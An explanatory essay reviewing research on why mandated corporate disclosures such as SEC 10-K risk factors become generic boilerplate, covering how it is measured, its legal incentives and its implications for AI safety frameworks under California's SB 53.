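# Why mandated corporate disclosures become boilerplate, and what that means for AI safety frameworks

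## What counts as boilerplate, and how is it measured?

A mandated disclosure is information that a law, rule or contract requires a company to publish or file. Public companies in the United States describe the risks they face in the Form 10-K, an annual report they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Large businesses operating in the United Kingdom publish a yearly statement on modern slavery in their operations and supply chains. Other rules cover climate risk and cybersecurity. Critics say companies fill all of these documents with boilerplate, which is generic wording that could appear in many companies' documents and tells a reader little about any one company.

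A bank can refuse a loan until the borrower opens its books, but someone buying a few shares has no such leverage. Congress originally mandated disclosure to give these investors information they couldn't demand themselves. The House report on the Securities Act of 1933 compared the required items to what "competent bankers" ask of borrowers (quoted in SEC, 2016). Those items were largely financial, but Congress has since used company filings for other purposes. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added information on mine safety, and a 2012 law added certain dealings with Iran.

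The intended readers of a 10-K are investors and the stock analysts who write research for them. SEC staff also review filings, and lawyers go through them when shareholders sue. It is less clear how many investors read them. Foley & Lardner's *Reinventing Public Company Disclosure* notes that the SEC asked in its 2016 request which types of investor use the filings. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, quote a remark from 2005 that risk factors are "almost meant not to be read, or relied upon". But they also cite a case in which someone did read the disclosures, a 2015 lawsuit in which shareholders faulted the online retailer Wayfair for discussing competition without naming its rival Overstock.

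How much a company reveals depends a good deal on the wording of the rule. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K governs the risk section of the 10-K, Item 1A. Until 2020 it required companies to disclose "the most significant factors" that make an investment speculative or risky (summarized in Jones Day, 2020). The current text (reproduced by FindLaw) requires "material factors" instead, meaning those important enough that a reasonable investor would want to know about them. It discourages companies from listing generic risks but doesn't forbid it. Lawyers call this a principles-based rule. Such rules state an objective for the disclosure (Alston & Bird, 2016) and leave management to evaluate what is significant (JD Supra).

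A prescriptive rule leaves managers less discretion. Under the SEC's rule on environmental proceedings, a company may choose the amount above which it reports a case, but that amount cannot exceed $1 million or 1% of its current assets, whichever is less. A company that faces a $2 million penalty has to report it, even if its managers think it insignificant. By contrast, an SEC reviewer could not point to a missing required fact when the building-materials company Eagle Materials warned in its 10-K for 2009 that economic and market conditions might affect the value of its pension assets. He called the warning "too broad and generic" and wrote that he could not see why the risk was unique to the company.

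The same question now arises for AI safety frameworks, documents in which developers describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. A framework may set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework since January 1, 2026. The requirement resembles Item 105 more than the environmental rule, since each developer describes its own approach in its own words. A developer could write that it tests its models rigorously for serious risks before release, which every competitor could also write, or it could name the tests and the score that would stop a release.

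### Four faults with one name

People use the word "boilerplate" for at least four different faults. A company may write what other companies write, repeat its own text from last year, leave out specifics, or make the same statement several times in one document. A disclosure can easily have one of these faults without the others. For example, a company may reprint the same detailed paragraph every year even though no other company has written anything like it. A company may also reword a paragraph every year and still leave out the specifics.

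*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) measured all four, and the density of numbers, in 75,991 annual reports from 1996 to 2013.

| Attribute | Measure | Median 10-K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boilerplate (wording shared across companies) | Words in sentences with a four-word phrase that at least 75% of firms use that year, as a share of all words | 29% |
| Stickiness (wording repeated from last year) | Words in sentences with an eight-word phrase from the firm's previous 10-K, as a share of all words | 67% |
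| Specificity | Names, places, dates, times, amounts and percentages per 1,000 words | 51 |
| Hard information | Informative numbers per 1,000 words, leaving out dates, section numbers and the like | 18 |
| Redundancy (repetition within the document) | Words in sentences that appear verbatim elsewhere in the same 10-K, as a share of all words | 6% |

The percentages overlap, because a single sentence can be common, old and redundant at once.

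The boilerplate measure comes from Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*. It looks for shared phrases, as plagiarism checks do, because two authors rarely write the same run of words by chance, even on the same subject. Their version, for companies outside the United States, flags four-word phrases that appear in at least 60% of a country's reports. They then discard phrases found in more than 80% of the country's reports or in at least 75% of reports worldwide. On inspection, the most common phrases were mostly harmless grammar ("as a result of") or language tied to regulation.

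The cut-offs are judgment calls. A phrase that appears in 65% of reports counts as boilerplate under the 60% cut-off but not under the 75% cut-off that Dyer and colleagues use. Under either, one flagged phrase makes the whole sentence count as boilerplate, even if the sentence contains a useful figure. Lang and Stice-Lawrence checked whether this mattered by exempting sentences that contained informative numbers, and their conclusions held.

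Stickiness has a similar problem. Suppose a company writes "Sales to our largest customer as a share of revenue were 17%" and the next year changes only the figure, to 31%. The first eight words match, so the whole sentence counts as carried over, although the increase would be important to investors.

Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, took another route for the part of the 10-K in which managers discuss the year's results (the MD&A). They treated each year's text as a list of word counts and compared the two lists by cosine similarity:

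similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

Here A and B are the two lists, the top line multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the products, and the bottom line corrects for the lengths of the lists. Texts with identical proportions of words score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. Word order doesn't affect the score, so "the supplier sued the company" and "the company sued the supplier" score 1. Brown and Tucker consider the discussion potentially uninformative if it barely changes after significant economic changes at the firm. But a company whose year was much like the last one has good reason to write much the same thing.

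Specificity is the measure that gets closest to what critics usually mean. Hope and colleagues count seven kinds of term: names of people, places and organizations, amounts of money, percentages, times and dates. Software called the Stanford Named Entity Recognizer finds them in the text. Then:

specificity = number of specific terms / total number of words

They illustrate the idea with two sentences that could describe the same company at the same time. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" has two specific terms, China and Microsoft, in nine words, so its specificity is 2/9, or about 0.22. "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier" has no specific terms in its ten words, so it scores 0.

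In practice, the researchers first remove filler words from the total. Without "our", "on" and "for", the first sentence scores 2/6, or 0.33, and the second still scores 0. Dyer and colleagues divide by all words, and the two teams also clean the documents differently. Specificity figures from the two studies therefore should not be compared with each other, though comparisons within either study are safer.

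Hope and colleagues tested the formula against human judgment by having accounting students rate 95 risk sections from 1 ("not specific at all") to 5 ("very specific"). Average ratings rose steadily from the fifth of documents that the formula scored lowest to the fifth it scored highest. Across the 94 ratings returned, the correlation between individual documents' scores and ratings was 0.51, which the researchers regard as high. That is good enough for comparing thousands of filings, but it leaves plenty of room for error about any single one.

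Hard information is a narrower measure than specificity. It counts numbers but leaves out dates and names such as "Microsoft", which specificity includes. Numbers are counted separately because a reader can check them later more easily than a general description. Climate researchers have a similar measure, the Cheap Talk Index, for vague corporate commitments.

Redundancy is the strictest of these measures, since a sentence no longer counts as redundant if one word is changed. Dyer and colleagues accept that they almost certainly understate the true level. Redundancy is also the fault least related to the others. A company can repeat an exact and important figure in its risk factors, the managers' discussion and the footnotes to the accounts, which wastes the reader's time but doesn't deprive them of information.

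### What the counts miss

Hope and colleagues reprint two real risk sections, one with high specificity and one with low. The high-specificity example is from the 2007 filing of Williams Controls, which made parts for heavy trucks. It names five customers and gives each one's share of sales for three years, including 17% for the Volvo Group in the latest year, which is information an investor can use. But it also says the company's products must comply with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration administers. That sentence is full of names, yet it would be equally true of any other company that sells vehicle parts in the United States. Nearly every risk in the filing also ends with some version of the warning that profit margins and stockholder value would suffer. Because the surrounding sentences differ, the redundancy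 measure would not detect most of this repetition.

The low-scoring filing is Tennant Company's from 2010, and much of it is as generic as its score suggests. Tennant warns of economic downturns and of trouble managing organizational changes. But it also discloses that its products generally cost more than its competitors', which may make it hard to compete in a weak economy. That is a real fact about Tennant's business, but it contains no name, date or amount for the software to find.

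Standard wording can also be true, and sometimes it is what the reader needs. If two companies have the same exposure, using the same sentence in both reports makes that easy to see. In a passage Lang and Stice-Lawrence quote, the body that writes US accounting standards distinguishes comparability from uniformity, saying that reports should make similar things look similar but also let real differences show. It is hard to check whether real differences show by counting words. Lang and Stice-Lawrence treat similarity to companies in the same industry as good and phrases common to a whole country as bad, but they concede that it is difficult to tell when similar text makes different things look alike. Dyer and colleagues leave open whether standardized or customized text is better in a given setting, since standard text may make an anomaly stand out. They also say they did not test how informative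 the attributes they measured are.

### Tests of informativeness

A direct test needs evidence from outside the document, such as whether readers react to it. Hope and colleagues calculated how far each company's share return departed from what a standard model predicted over the three trading days around its 10-K filing. They counted rises and falls alike as signs that investors had learned something, because a specific account of a risk may turn out better or worse than investors had feared. After controlling for the reaction to the company's earnings announcement, the length of the filing and the number of risk-related words, among other things, they found larger moves where the risk section was more specific.

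The pattern could arise because companies with volatile share prices also happen to write specific risk sections. To check, the researchers paired the risk sections from 2006 with share returns from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the section in annual reports. If a lasting trait of the company explained the pattern, the pattern should have appeared in the earlier returns too, but it did not.

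Another test is whether the text helps predict later events. Hope and colleagues summarize work by Campbell and colleagues (2014), who counted risk-related words in Item 1A and found that the count was related to the later volatility of the company's shares, even after accounting for past volatility. That adjustment matters because a company with a volatile share price has more risk to write about. Anyone can look up the price history, so the text is informative only to the extent that it improves on predictions made from that history.

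Hope and colleagues also used a test that compares readers' judgments with later events. Morgan Stanley requires its analysts to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic price for each share alongside their main forecast. If an analyst understands a company's risks, a wider gap between the two prices should predict a larger error in the main forecast a year later. The researchers checked whether this link was stronger for companies with specific risk sections.

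These tests have limits. If a share price doesn't move after a disclosure, the text may be empty, or investors may already have known what was in it. Results can also depend on which readers are studied. Brown and Tucker found that share prices respond more when managers rewrite more of their discussion, but analysts' earnings forecasts do not. And a price test is of little use when the main readers are campaigners, regulators or safety researchers, who do not trade on what they read. The prediction test probably suits AI safety frameworks better. One could ask whether an outsider, given only the text, could have predicted what the developer would do when a model reached a capability threshold.

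### Low from the start, or falling?

Showing that a disclosure has *become* boilerplate requires evidence that it was once more informative. If a document was as vague in its first year as in its tenth, the rule or the incentives were probably weak from the beginning, and a remedy for decay, such as making companies refresh the text every year, would do little to improve it.

An average can fall because different companies have entered the sample, so Dyer and colleagues repeated their analysis on a constant set of firms. A ratio can also fall while the amount of information grows. In the sample of Hope and colleagues, the average risk section grew from 4,193 words in 2006 to 6,051 in 2011, while specificity slipped from 5.57% to 5.22%. The number of specific terms rose, but more slowly than the number of words. Later filings therefore gave readers more facts but also more padding, and whether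 that counts as deterioration depends on how much the padding bothers the reader. It seems wise to look at the number of specific terms as well as the ratio.

Stickiness must be interpreted differently, because it cannot exist in the first year and will naturally be high in the second. It becomes a warning sign when a company rewrites less and less even as its circumstances change. The evidence of drift is stronger if readers also react less to the text. Brown and Tucker found this pattern in managers' discussions. Over about a decade, the yearly changes shrank while the documents grew longer, and share prices came to respond less to the changes that remained.

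California's requirement for AI safety frameworks has been in force for eleven months. Some developers published frameworks voluntarily before that, but researchers can so far measure only the current level of boilerplate in those written under the law. Measuring a trend will take several more years of frameworks.

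## Did SEC risk factors become less informative?

Risk factors have a long record that can help us judge whether a mandated disclosure becomes less informative over time. Before 2005, they appeared mainly in the documents companies file when offering shares to the public and in foreign companies' annual reports. The SEC (2005) then required them in the 10-K. The requirement applied to financial years ending on or after December 1, 2005, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. Companies had to write risk factors in plain English and report material changes in their quarterly filings. The SEC discouraged them from repeating the whole list every quarter, and it exempted companies that used the simpler forms for small businesses.

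The wording gave companies a lot of discretion. The SEC's 2004 proposal, which Rothenberg described for the law firm Pillsbury, covered factors that "may adversely affect the issuer's business, operations, industry or financial position". The final version asked for "the most significant factors" and required only a description in words, so a company could comply without giving any figures.

### The first years

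Early research suggested that the rule was working. Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies wrote most about the risks they actually had. According to a summary by Hope and colleagues, companies with heavy debts discussed debt more and companies with low taxes discussed tax more, which suggests that they had not all copied the same list. Share prices also fell further around the filing date when a company used more risk-related words, and Hope and colleagues later found that this effect was stronger where the text was specific.

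Lenders seem to have benefited too. Chiu et al. (2017) found that credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, became cheaper after companies began publishing risk factors. They argue that traders had been charging extra for not knowing what the risks were. Disclosures about a company's finances and the risks specific to it mattered most.

Hope and colleagues studied 14,865 filings from 2006 to 2011. Their main result is that share prices move more when the risk section is more specific. The effect is statistically solid but small. A one-standard-deviation increase in specificity went with an extra price move of 0.08 percentage points, about a fiftieth of the average 4% move around a filing, and with about 2% more trading volume. Dates and amounts of money had the clearest effect, while names of people, places and organizations had no statistically significant effect. The effect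 appeared only among companies that spent nothing on research and development, which presumably have fewer secrets to protect.

The placebo test on share returns from before the mandate showed no statistically significant effect (the t-statistic was 0.57, and the usual threshold is about 2). The same test on trading volume also showed no significant effect.

The results for analysts are more striking, though they come from only 627 company-years and one bank, Morgan Stanley. On average, the gap between an analyst's optimistic and pessimistic price forecasts was 63% of the main forecast, and the main forecast missed by 20%. Wider gaps predicted larger misses overall, but this relationship held only for companies with the most specific fifth of risk sections, not for those with the least specific fifth. Analysts also gave narrower gaps for the companies with the most specific risk sections.

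None of this shows whether the section became less informative. Hope and colleagues pooled all six years, so an effect that was strong in 2006 and weak in 2011 could give the same average as one that never changed.

### Longer filings, and what filled them

Dyer and colleagues studied the whole 10-K from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. The number of words in boilerplate sentences tripled, as did the number in sentences carried over from the year before. Exact repetition within a report rose from 800 words to almost 3,300. Specificity and the density of informative numbers fell nearly every year.

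Boilerplate tripled while the reports themselves doubled in length, so its share of the text rose by about half. For example, a report that was 20% boilerplate would become 30% boilerplate, or slightly less on the exact figures. Estimates that hold company size, debt, losses and similar traits fixed also show boilerplate growing faster than the reports, with boilerplate words increasing by about 6% a year and total words by about 4%.

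The same is true of specificity, which fell by about 0.7 terms per 1,000 words each year with those traits held fixed, or 12 to 13 terms over the whole period, against a median of 51. Despite this substantial drop in density, the typical 10-K of 2013 still contained more names, dates and amounts than the typical 10-K of 1996, judging by these figures. Similarly, the risk sections in Hope and colleagues' sample gained facts while their density fell.

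The researchers identified what the new text was about using software that infers topics from words that tend to occur together. Of its 150 topics, three account for virtually all of the growth: fair value and impairment (how companies estimate what their assets are worth), internal controls over financial reporting, and risk factors. Each grew sharply in the year its rule took effect. Text on these topics tends to be more repetitive and less specific than the rest of the 10-K, so its growth made the average 10-K worse on both measures.

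This changes how one should read the trend. A 10-K can become more generic on average even if no existing paragraph gets worse, simply because a new rule adds text that was generic to begin with. A good part of the deterioration that Dyer and colleagues measured seems to be of this kind. Companies to which a requirement was less relevant didn't respond with a short answer, either. They added text like everyone else, and theirs was particularly generic. (Fair value was a partial exception, since companies appear to have tailored that text more to their own circumstances.)

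Generic text can still contain new information. *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same three researchers about an earlier version of the paper, reported that risk factors were the only growing topic that seemed to tell investors anything new. Risk factor disclosure coincided with more trading around the filing date and helped predict how strongly a company's shares would later move with the market. The text on internal controls and fair value did neither.

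### After the financial crisis

The most direct evidence of decline comes from *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019), which compares market reactions to risk factor disclosures in 2006–2008 and 2009–2014. In the early period, share, option and bond prices moved when companies made risk disclosures that investors would not have expected. In the later period, these reactions were significantly weaker.

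They also compared the disclosures with a measure other than market reactions, the Altman Z-score, which combines several financial ratios to estimate how close a company is to bankruptcy. In the early years, companies' risk disclosures were related to their later bankruptcy risk, but this relationship also weakened significantly after the crisis.

The bankruptcy result matters because price reactions can also fade when investors get the news elsewhere or stop reading. Neither would weaken the relationship between a company's risk section and its later finances.

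Some of the fall after 2008 may be a return from an exceptional period to a normal one. In 2006 investors were seeing many of these lists for the first time, so an unusual amount of the content was new to them. The crisis then pushed many companies toward failure at once, which gave any text about risk more to predict. Even so, the decline appears in three markets and in one outcome outside them, so it's hard to attribute all of it to timing.

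Beatty and colleagues then sorted the disclosures into new, repeated and discontinued to find out which had lost their effect. The decline came from new disclosures and, in the option and bond markets, also from risks that companies had dropped since the previous year. Repeated text did not drive the decline, which makes it hard to blame copying and pasting.

Text repeated from the previous year's filing would hardly have moved prices before or after the crisis, because investors had already seen it. Investors learn most from what a filing adds, and they learned less from those additions after the crisis. A rule that made companies rewrite their risk sections every year would not have fixed this.

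The finding doesn't rule out companies copying from each other, however. A paragraph can be new to one company's 10-K even though its lawyers took it from a competitor's. So the evidence counts against stickiness as the cause of the decline but leaves open whether boilerplate caused it.

### New risks, borrowed words

The Covid-19 pandemic tested both the foresight and the originality of companies' risk factors, and companies did poorly on foresight. Of 2,427 risk sections filed in 2018 by companies outside health care, fewer than 21% contained any of 18 terms such as "pandemic", "epidemic" or "infectious disease". The insurer CNO Financial used the word "pandemic" more than any other company, but its discussion was only two paragraphs long and gave no specifics.

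Disease warnings also failed to predict which industries' shares would fall most. If companies had known their own exposure, the industries that mentioned disease most often should have had the worst returns when the virus spread. Instead, the correlation between mentions and returns was slightly positive, at 0.137, between February 3 and March 23, 2020. Oil shares lost nearly 60%, though fewer than 6% of oil companies had mentioned disease. Food companies had mentioned it often, and their shares held up better than almost any others.

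This is a harsh test, because the rule at the time required only the most significant factors, and a manager in 2018 could reasonably have left out a pandemic. Oil prices also collapsed partly because Saudi Arabia and Russia started a price war, and a food company that lists avian flu may be concerned about disease in its poultry rather than a lockdown. The figures come from a single year, so they can show that warnings were sparse but not that they had become sparser.

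After Covid-19 arrived, the share of companies that had mentioned it in an SEC filing rose from 0.7% by January 31, 2020 to 22% a month later, 64% by the end of March and 99.6% by the end of May, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Spread of Covid-19 Disclosure* (2020). Some of the delay reflects the filing calendar, since many companies had no report due until spring.

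Companies often copied their risk factors from one another. The law professors Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati, Xuan Liu and Adam Pritchard studied the pandemic risk factors of 3,000 companies from January 2020 to the end of 2023. In a passage quoted by the law firm Allen Matkins, they report that companies played "follow the leader" with the first disclosures, which produced a considerable amount of boilerplate. Companies were then slow to change it "even when the facts on the ground have evolved". An investor who had read other companies' filings would already have seen the copied text, even though it was new to the company that adopted it. Such copying may be part of what Beatty and colleagues detected after 2008, although their data end six years before the pandemic.

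*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examines how companies describe AI, a more recent risk, in their 10-K filings, and *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) gives a practical test for annual reports. A statement is boilerplate if it would fit any other company that mentions adopting AI, such as "AI poses risks to our business that we continue to monitor." To reach the next grade, "moderate", a company must name a particular area of risk, a mechanism or a regulation, but it doesn't have to say what it is doing about it.

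This test would credit a retailer for explaining how its chatbot might promise customers refunds they aren't owed, which a count of names and numbers would not. But a company can still pass by naming a regulation that binds all of its competitors. The test also goes beyond the SEC's Item 105, which covers risks but not a company's response to them, so a 10-K could comply fully and still rate only as moderate.

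### What the edits reveal

Several studies have found that changes to the risk section are informative. Gaulin (2019), in *Risk Fact or Fiction*, examined each risk factor separately and found that managers add new ones and remove old ones as their expectations of bad outcomes change. He considers this inconsistent with pure copying and pasting.

In *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium*, Lyle, Riedl and Siano (2021) applied a similar idea to filings from 2006 to 2019. The SEC requires a heading for each risk, so software can compare each year's headings with the previous year's and list the additions and deletions. The average filing had 32 risk factors. Companies in the most active fifth added or removed about 16 in a year, and those in the least active fifth fewer than one.

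The researchers also studied option prices, which reflect how much traders expect a share price to swing. Traders usually pay for more volatility than actually follows, and in theory they pay a larger premium when they are less sure how risky the company is. Among otherwise similar companies, the premium was lower for those that had added or dropped many risk factors. The variance implied by their option prices was roughly 51% above the variance that followed, compared with 58% for companies that had changed almost none. A change in the section's total length had no detectable relationship with the premium.

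This result can be right even if Beatty and colleagues are also right that option traders reacted less to new and discontinued risks after the crisis. Lyle and colleagues pooled fourteen years of filings, so the relationship they found could have weakened after 2008 without disappearing. Their sample is also tilted toward larger companies, with an average market value of about $6.1 billion, so small companies may be different.

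Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) pose a more serious challenge in *Lazy Prices*. They argue that when share prices don't react on the filing date, this shows only that investors weren't paying attention. Their main example is Baxter International, a maker of medical products. In its 10-K of February 23, 2010, Baxter mentioned its Colleague infusion pump far more often than the year before. It had previously warned of possible additional charges related to the pump, but now wrote of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price didn't move. Two months later the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps, and soon afterwards that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares lost more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles.

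Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern across US public companies from 1995 to 2014. They used four measures of how much each report differed from the previous one, including the smallest number of edits needed to turn the old text into the new (NBER, *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*). An investor who bought companies that had barely edited their reports, and bet against those that had edited them most, would have earned 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month beyond what standard models predict.

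For edits to the risk section alone, the figure was 1.88 points a month, or over 22% a year. That estimate is imprecise, since its t-statistic implies a range from about 0.5 to 3.2 points, but even the low end is a large return for comparing two public documents. Most edits (86%) were negative in tone. Few investors seem to have read the filings. Cohen and colleagues cite Loughran and McDonald's finding that investors download the average annual report from the SEC's website only 28.4 times immediately after the company files it.

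Quarterly updates show something similar. *Risk Factor Disclosures* (2023) found that companies that updated their risk factors between annual reports later had lower returns than companies that didn't, so investors had not fully reacted when the updates came out.

These results weaken Beatty and colleagues' evidence from price reactions. If investors overlook the text, a smaller price reaction is poor evidence that the text is less informative. Their bankruptcy evidence holds up better. Cohen and colleagues found that edits to the 10-K predict later earnings and even bankruptcies, but they measured this over the whole period, so the text's predictive value could still have declined within it.

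They also make unchanged text informative. On average, a company that reprints its report has no bad news coming, but readers can infer this only because other companies edit theirs when trouble is coming. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate* defends repetition in a neighboring regime. It reports that in more than 23,000 mutual fund filings from 2011 to 2022, about 80% of the wording on strategy and main risks came from the year before, and it argues that the system isn't failing.

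### How much was lost

SEC risk factors probably did become less informative, but in fewer ways than complaints about boilerplate suggest. Newly added risk factors were a weaker guide to a company's prospects in 2009–2014 than in 2006–2008. Specific facts also became harder to find, because companies added words faster than they added facts. But the number of facts did not fall, and companies added much of the generic text in the modern 10-K when new rules came in, without removing more informative text to make room for it.

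A company's decision to add, drop or reword a risk remained at least partly informative. But someone who reads only the latest filing misses most of that information. Financial tables show last year's figures next to this year's, but to see how the risk section changed, readers have to find the old version and compare the two themselves.

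## Why do companies write generic text when investors reward specifics?

The reward for being specific is small and uncertain. Hope and colleagues found that share prices move more when a risk section is specific, but the price can fall. Managers also gain little from helping analysts see how badly things could go, but a shareholder lawsuit can be very expensive. A company may therefore reasonably write its risk factors to protect itself in court rather than to inform investors.

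### The 1995 safe harbor

Suppose a company predicts that its sales will grow by 10% next year. Sales fall instead, the share price drops, and shareholders sue because the prediction misled them. Congress worried that suits like this discouraged managers from making forecasts at all. In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 it created a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Under the U.S. Code, the company in this example can escape liability in any of three ways:

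1. It labeled the prediction as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results differ.
2. The prediction was immaterial.
3. The shareholders fail to prove that an executive who made or approved the prediction knew it was false or misleading.

Companies have good reason to prefer relying on warnings. A judge can compare the prediction with the warning at the start of the case and dismiss the claim without asking what anyone at the company knew. If the warning fails, the parties may have to argue over what executives knew, and the company may have to hand over internal documents, which is expensive. Courts also let companies rely on warnings printed elsewhere, so a press release or a call with investors can refer to the risk section of the 10-K, and that one section can protect a year of forecasts.

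The safe harbor applies to private lawsuits but not to SEC enforcement, and it excludes financial statements and initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. Judges had already developed a similar protection, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, for forecasts that come with sufficient warnings.

On paper, the law discourages boilerplate. The congressional report on the 1995 law ruled out boilerplate warnings, and courts have refused to protect companies whose warnings stayed the same while their risks changed. In *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, the law firm Katten calls it well settled that a warning is insufficient if it would apply to any company.

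### What judges and SEC staff object to

*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) examines whether judges follow these principles. The study covers more than 500 judicial opinions from 1996 to 2015 on requests to dismiss suits over forward-looking statements. Judges ruled explicitly on the warnings in 409 of the opinions, accepting them in 264 and rejecting them in 145. These figures come from the 2018 working paper.

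When judges rejected warnings, they cited the omission of a material risk more often than vagueness (51 times versus 35). When they accepted warnings, they praised specific or tailored language 57 times, but they also cited length (30 times) and similarity to wording that earlier courts had approved (13 times). One judge noted in Motorola's favor that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages.

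The researchers then compared the risk sections in 144 lawsuits filed after the 10-K requirement began, measuring the length and specificity of each company's section relative to its most similar competitor's. Judges were less likely to find the warnings inadequate when the section was longer or less specific. Sections at the 75th percentile for length had a 7.6% lower probability of an adverse ruling than those at the 25th (apparently meaning percentage points). Sections at the 25th percentile for specificity had a 13.7% lower probability than those at the 75th. The result for length weakened when the researchers controlled for the topics covered.

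Companies probably write generic text because a specific warning covers fewer outcomes. If a company warns that floods could close its factory in Thailand and a fire then closes its factory in Mexico, the warning is of little use in court. A warning that "events beyond our control could disrupt our operations" covers both. AI developers may face the same incentive, since a developer that can be penalized for breaking its own safety framework has a reason to keep its promises vague.

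The conflict between investors and lawyers may be less severe than it looks, because courts and investors seem to respond to different details. Favorable rulings were linked mainly to the absence of names of people, places and organizations, not to the absence of numbers. Hope and colleagues found that share prices responded to dates and amounts of money but not detectably to names. If both results hold, companies could add many of the facts investors respond to with little added legal risk. The court result comes from a small sample, though, so it is weak evidence on its own.

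SEC staff send comment letters to question a company's filing and ask for changes. In a random sample of 200 such letters about risk factors, staff asked for more specificity 84 times, asked companies to add a risk 57 times, and asked them to remove one only 7 times. A company that wants to avoid a second letter will therefore tend to write more.

But SEC staff were less likely to send a letter in the first place when a company's wording was common in its industry. Across about 33,000 annual filings, those at the 75th percentile for shared industry wording were about 0.5 percentage points less likely to draw a letter than those at the 25th. Only about 5% of the filings drew such a letter, so this is a reduction of roughly a tenth. Wording common across the whole market had no such effect. SEC staff specialize by industry, so they may notice filings that differ from others in the same industry.

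Neither result proves that boilerplate works. The court sample contains only companies that shareholders had already sued, and plaintiffs' lawyers choose their cases. If specific warnings deter lawyers from bringing all but the strongest suits, companies with specific warnings will lose more often in court even though the warnings helped them. The SEC does not reveal which filings it reviews, but the result was similar among companies that had received at least one letter on any subject that year. Cazier and colleagues also accept that filings with more boilerplate could be better in ways the study did not measure.

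### Fear of lawsuits also makes companies update

Liability does not seem to be the whole explanation. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) found that companies more likely to be sued tended to write better risk factors. They compared companies at high and low risk of a securities fraud suit, both before 2005, when risk factors in annual reports were voluntary, and after the SEC required them. Their 2014 working paper covers 181 high-risk and 112 low-risk companies from 1996 to 2010.

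High-risk companies wrote more. Their median risk section grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010, while the low-risk median never passed 600 words before the mandate. But before the mandate, high-risk companies also wrote more readably and repeated themselves less from year to year. Of all the distinct three-word phrases in two successive years' texts, the median share that appeared in both was about 61% for high-risk companies and 77% for low-risk ones. Longer risk sections were also associated with more volatile share prices the following year at high-risk companies, but not at low-risk ones, so the threat of a lawsuit seems to have produced somewhat informative text.

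Most of these differences shrank or disappeared after the SEC's rule. Low-risk companies wrote much more, and the two groups' risk sections became about equally informative. Low-risk companies also rewrote heavily in 2005, but they quickly returned to their old level of repetition. The gap in repetition between the groups still closed, which may mean high-risk companies had begun to repeat themselves more.

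These findings are compatible with the court rulings because Cazier and colleagues found an advantage in general wording, while Nelson and Pritchard studied wording repeated from the previous year, which courts dislike. A well-advised company would keep its warnings broad but revise them often. Liability can explain why risk factors are long and vague, but it doesn't explain well why companies repeat them from year to year.

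The risk of being sued probably explains why risk sections seldom get shorter. Nelson and Pritchard found that a company's risk section grew when its risk of being sued rose, but they found no corresponding cut when that risk fell.

### Safety in resembling peers

Copying takes less effort than drafting from scratch, and advisers have made it easier. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told Cazier and colleagues that his firm keeps a database of risk factors from 10-K filings to help clients write their own. The firm also tracks the SEC's comments to estimate how likely a client's draft is to draw a comment letter. Research by McMullin, which Cazier and colleagues cite, suggests that companies with the same auditor come to share wording.

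In a 1997 article on corporate contracts, the legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner offered a general theory of why standard terms persist. A term that many companies have used brings learning benefits, because others have already found its mistakes and courts may have ruled on its meaning. It also brings network benefits if many companies keep using it, because future rulings on one company's contract will clarify the term for the others. A company that writes its own, better term gives up both benefits, so everyone may stay with a mediocre one.

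The theory fits risk factors fairly well. One court accepted the warnings of the data-storage company Fusion-io partly because they were "virtually identical" to language an appeals court had approved. Original wording would not have had that advantage. Network benefits seem less important here than in contracts. Both sides of a contract must agree on what a clause means, but an investor doesn't need two companies to describe the risk of a factory fire in the same words.

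Companies also copy text in IPO documents, which the 1995 safe harbor does not cover. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) examined why they do this even though boilerplate can cost them money and attract lawsuits. The explanation that best fit the data was that boilerplate substitutes for producing information. A company willing to pay for it can skip some of the work of investigating its own business, or obscure something sensitive. The bespeaks caution doctrine may still protect forecasts in an IPO, so this finding doesn't rule out a legal motive, but it suggests that changing the 1995 safe harbor alone would leave a good deal of boilerplate in place.

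### Competitors, habit and absent readers

Some vagueness is deliberate. A company that names its only supplier or describes a weakness in its product helps competitors as well as investors. Economists call this harm a proprietary cost. Nelson and Pritchard argue that risk factors are especially sensitive because they describe a company's vulnerabilities, and that managers may also fear that publicizing them will hurt their careers, but they tested neither idea. The best evidence is indirect. Hope and colleagues found that share prices responded to specificity only at companies with no research and development spending.

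The need to keep information from competitors cannot explain much of the generic text, however. A warning that a recession might reduce sales protects no secrets, and a company could leave it out without telling competitors anything.

Habit better explains sentences like that. As Nelson and Pritchard describe, managers and lawyers usually start from last year's filing and revise it. Keeping an old paragraph takes almost no effort, while someone has to take responsibility for deleting it. Nelson and Pritchard expect a risk factor to survive until it becomes obviously irrelevant, as warnings about the "Year 2000" computer problem did in 2001.

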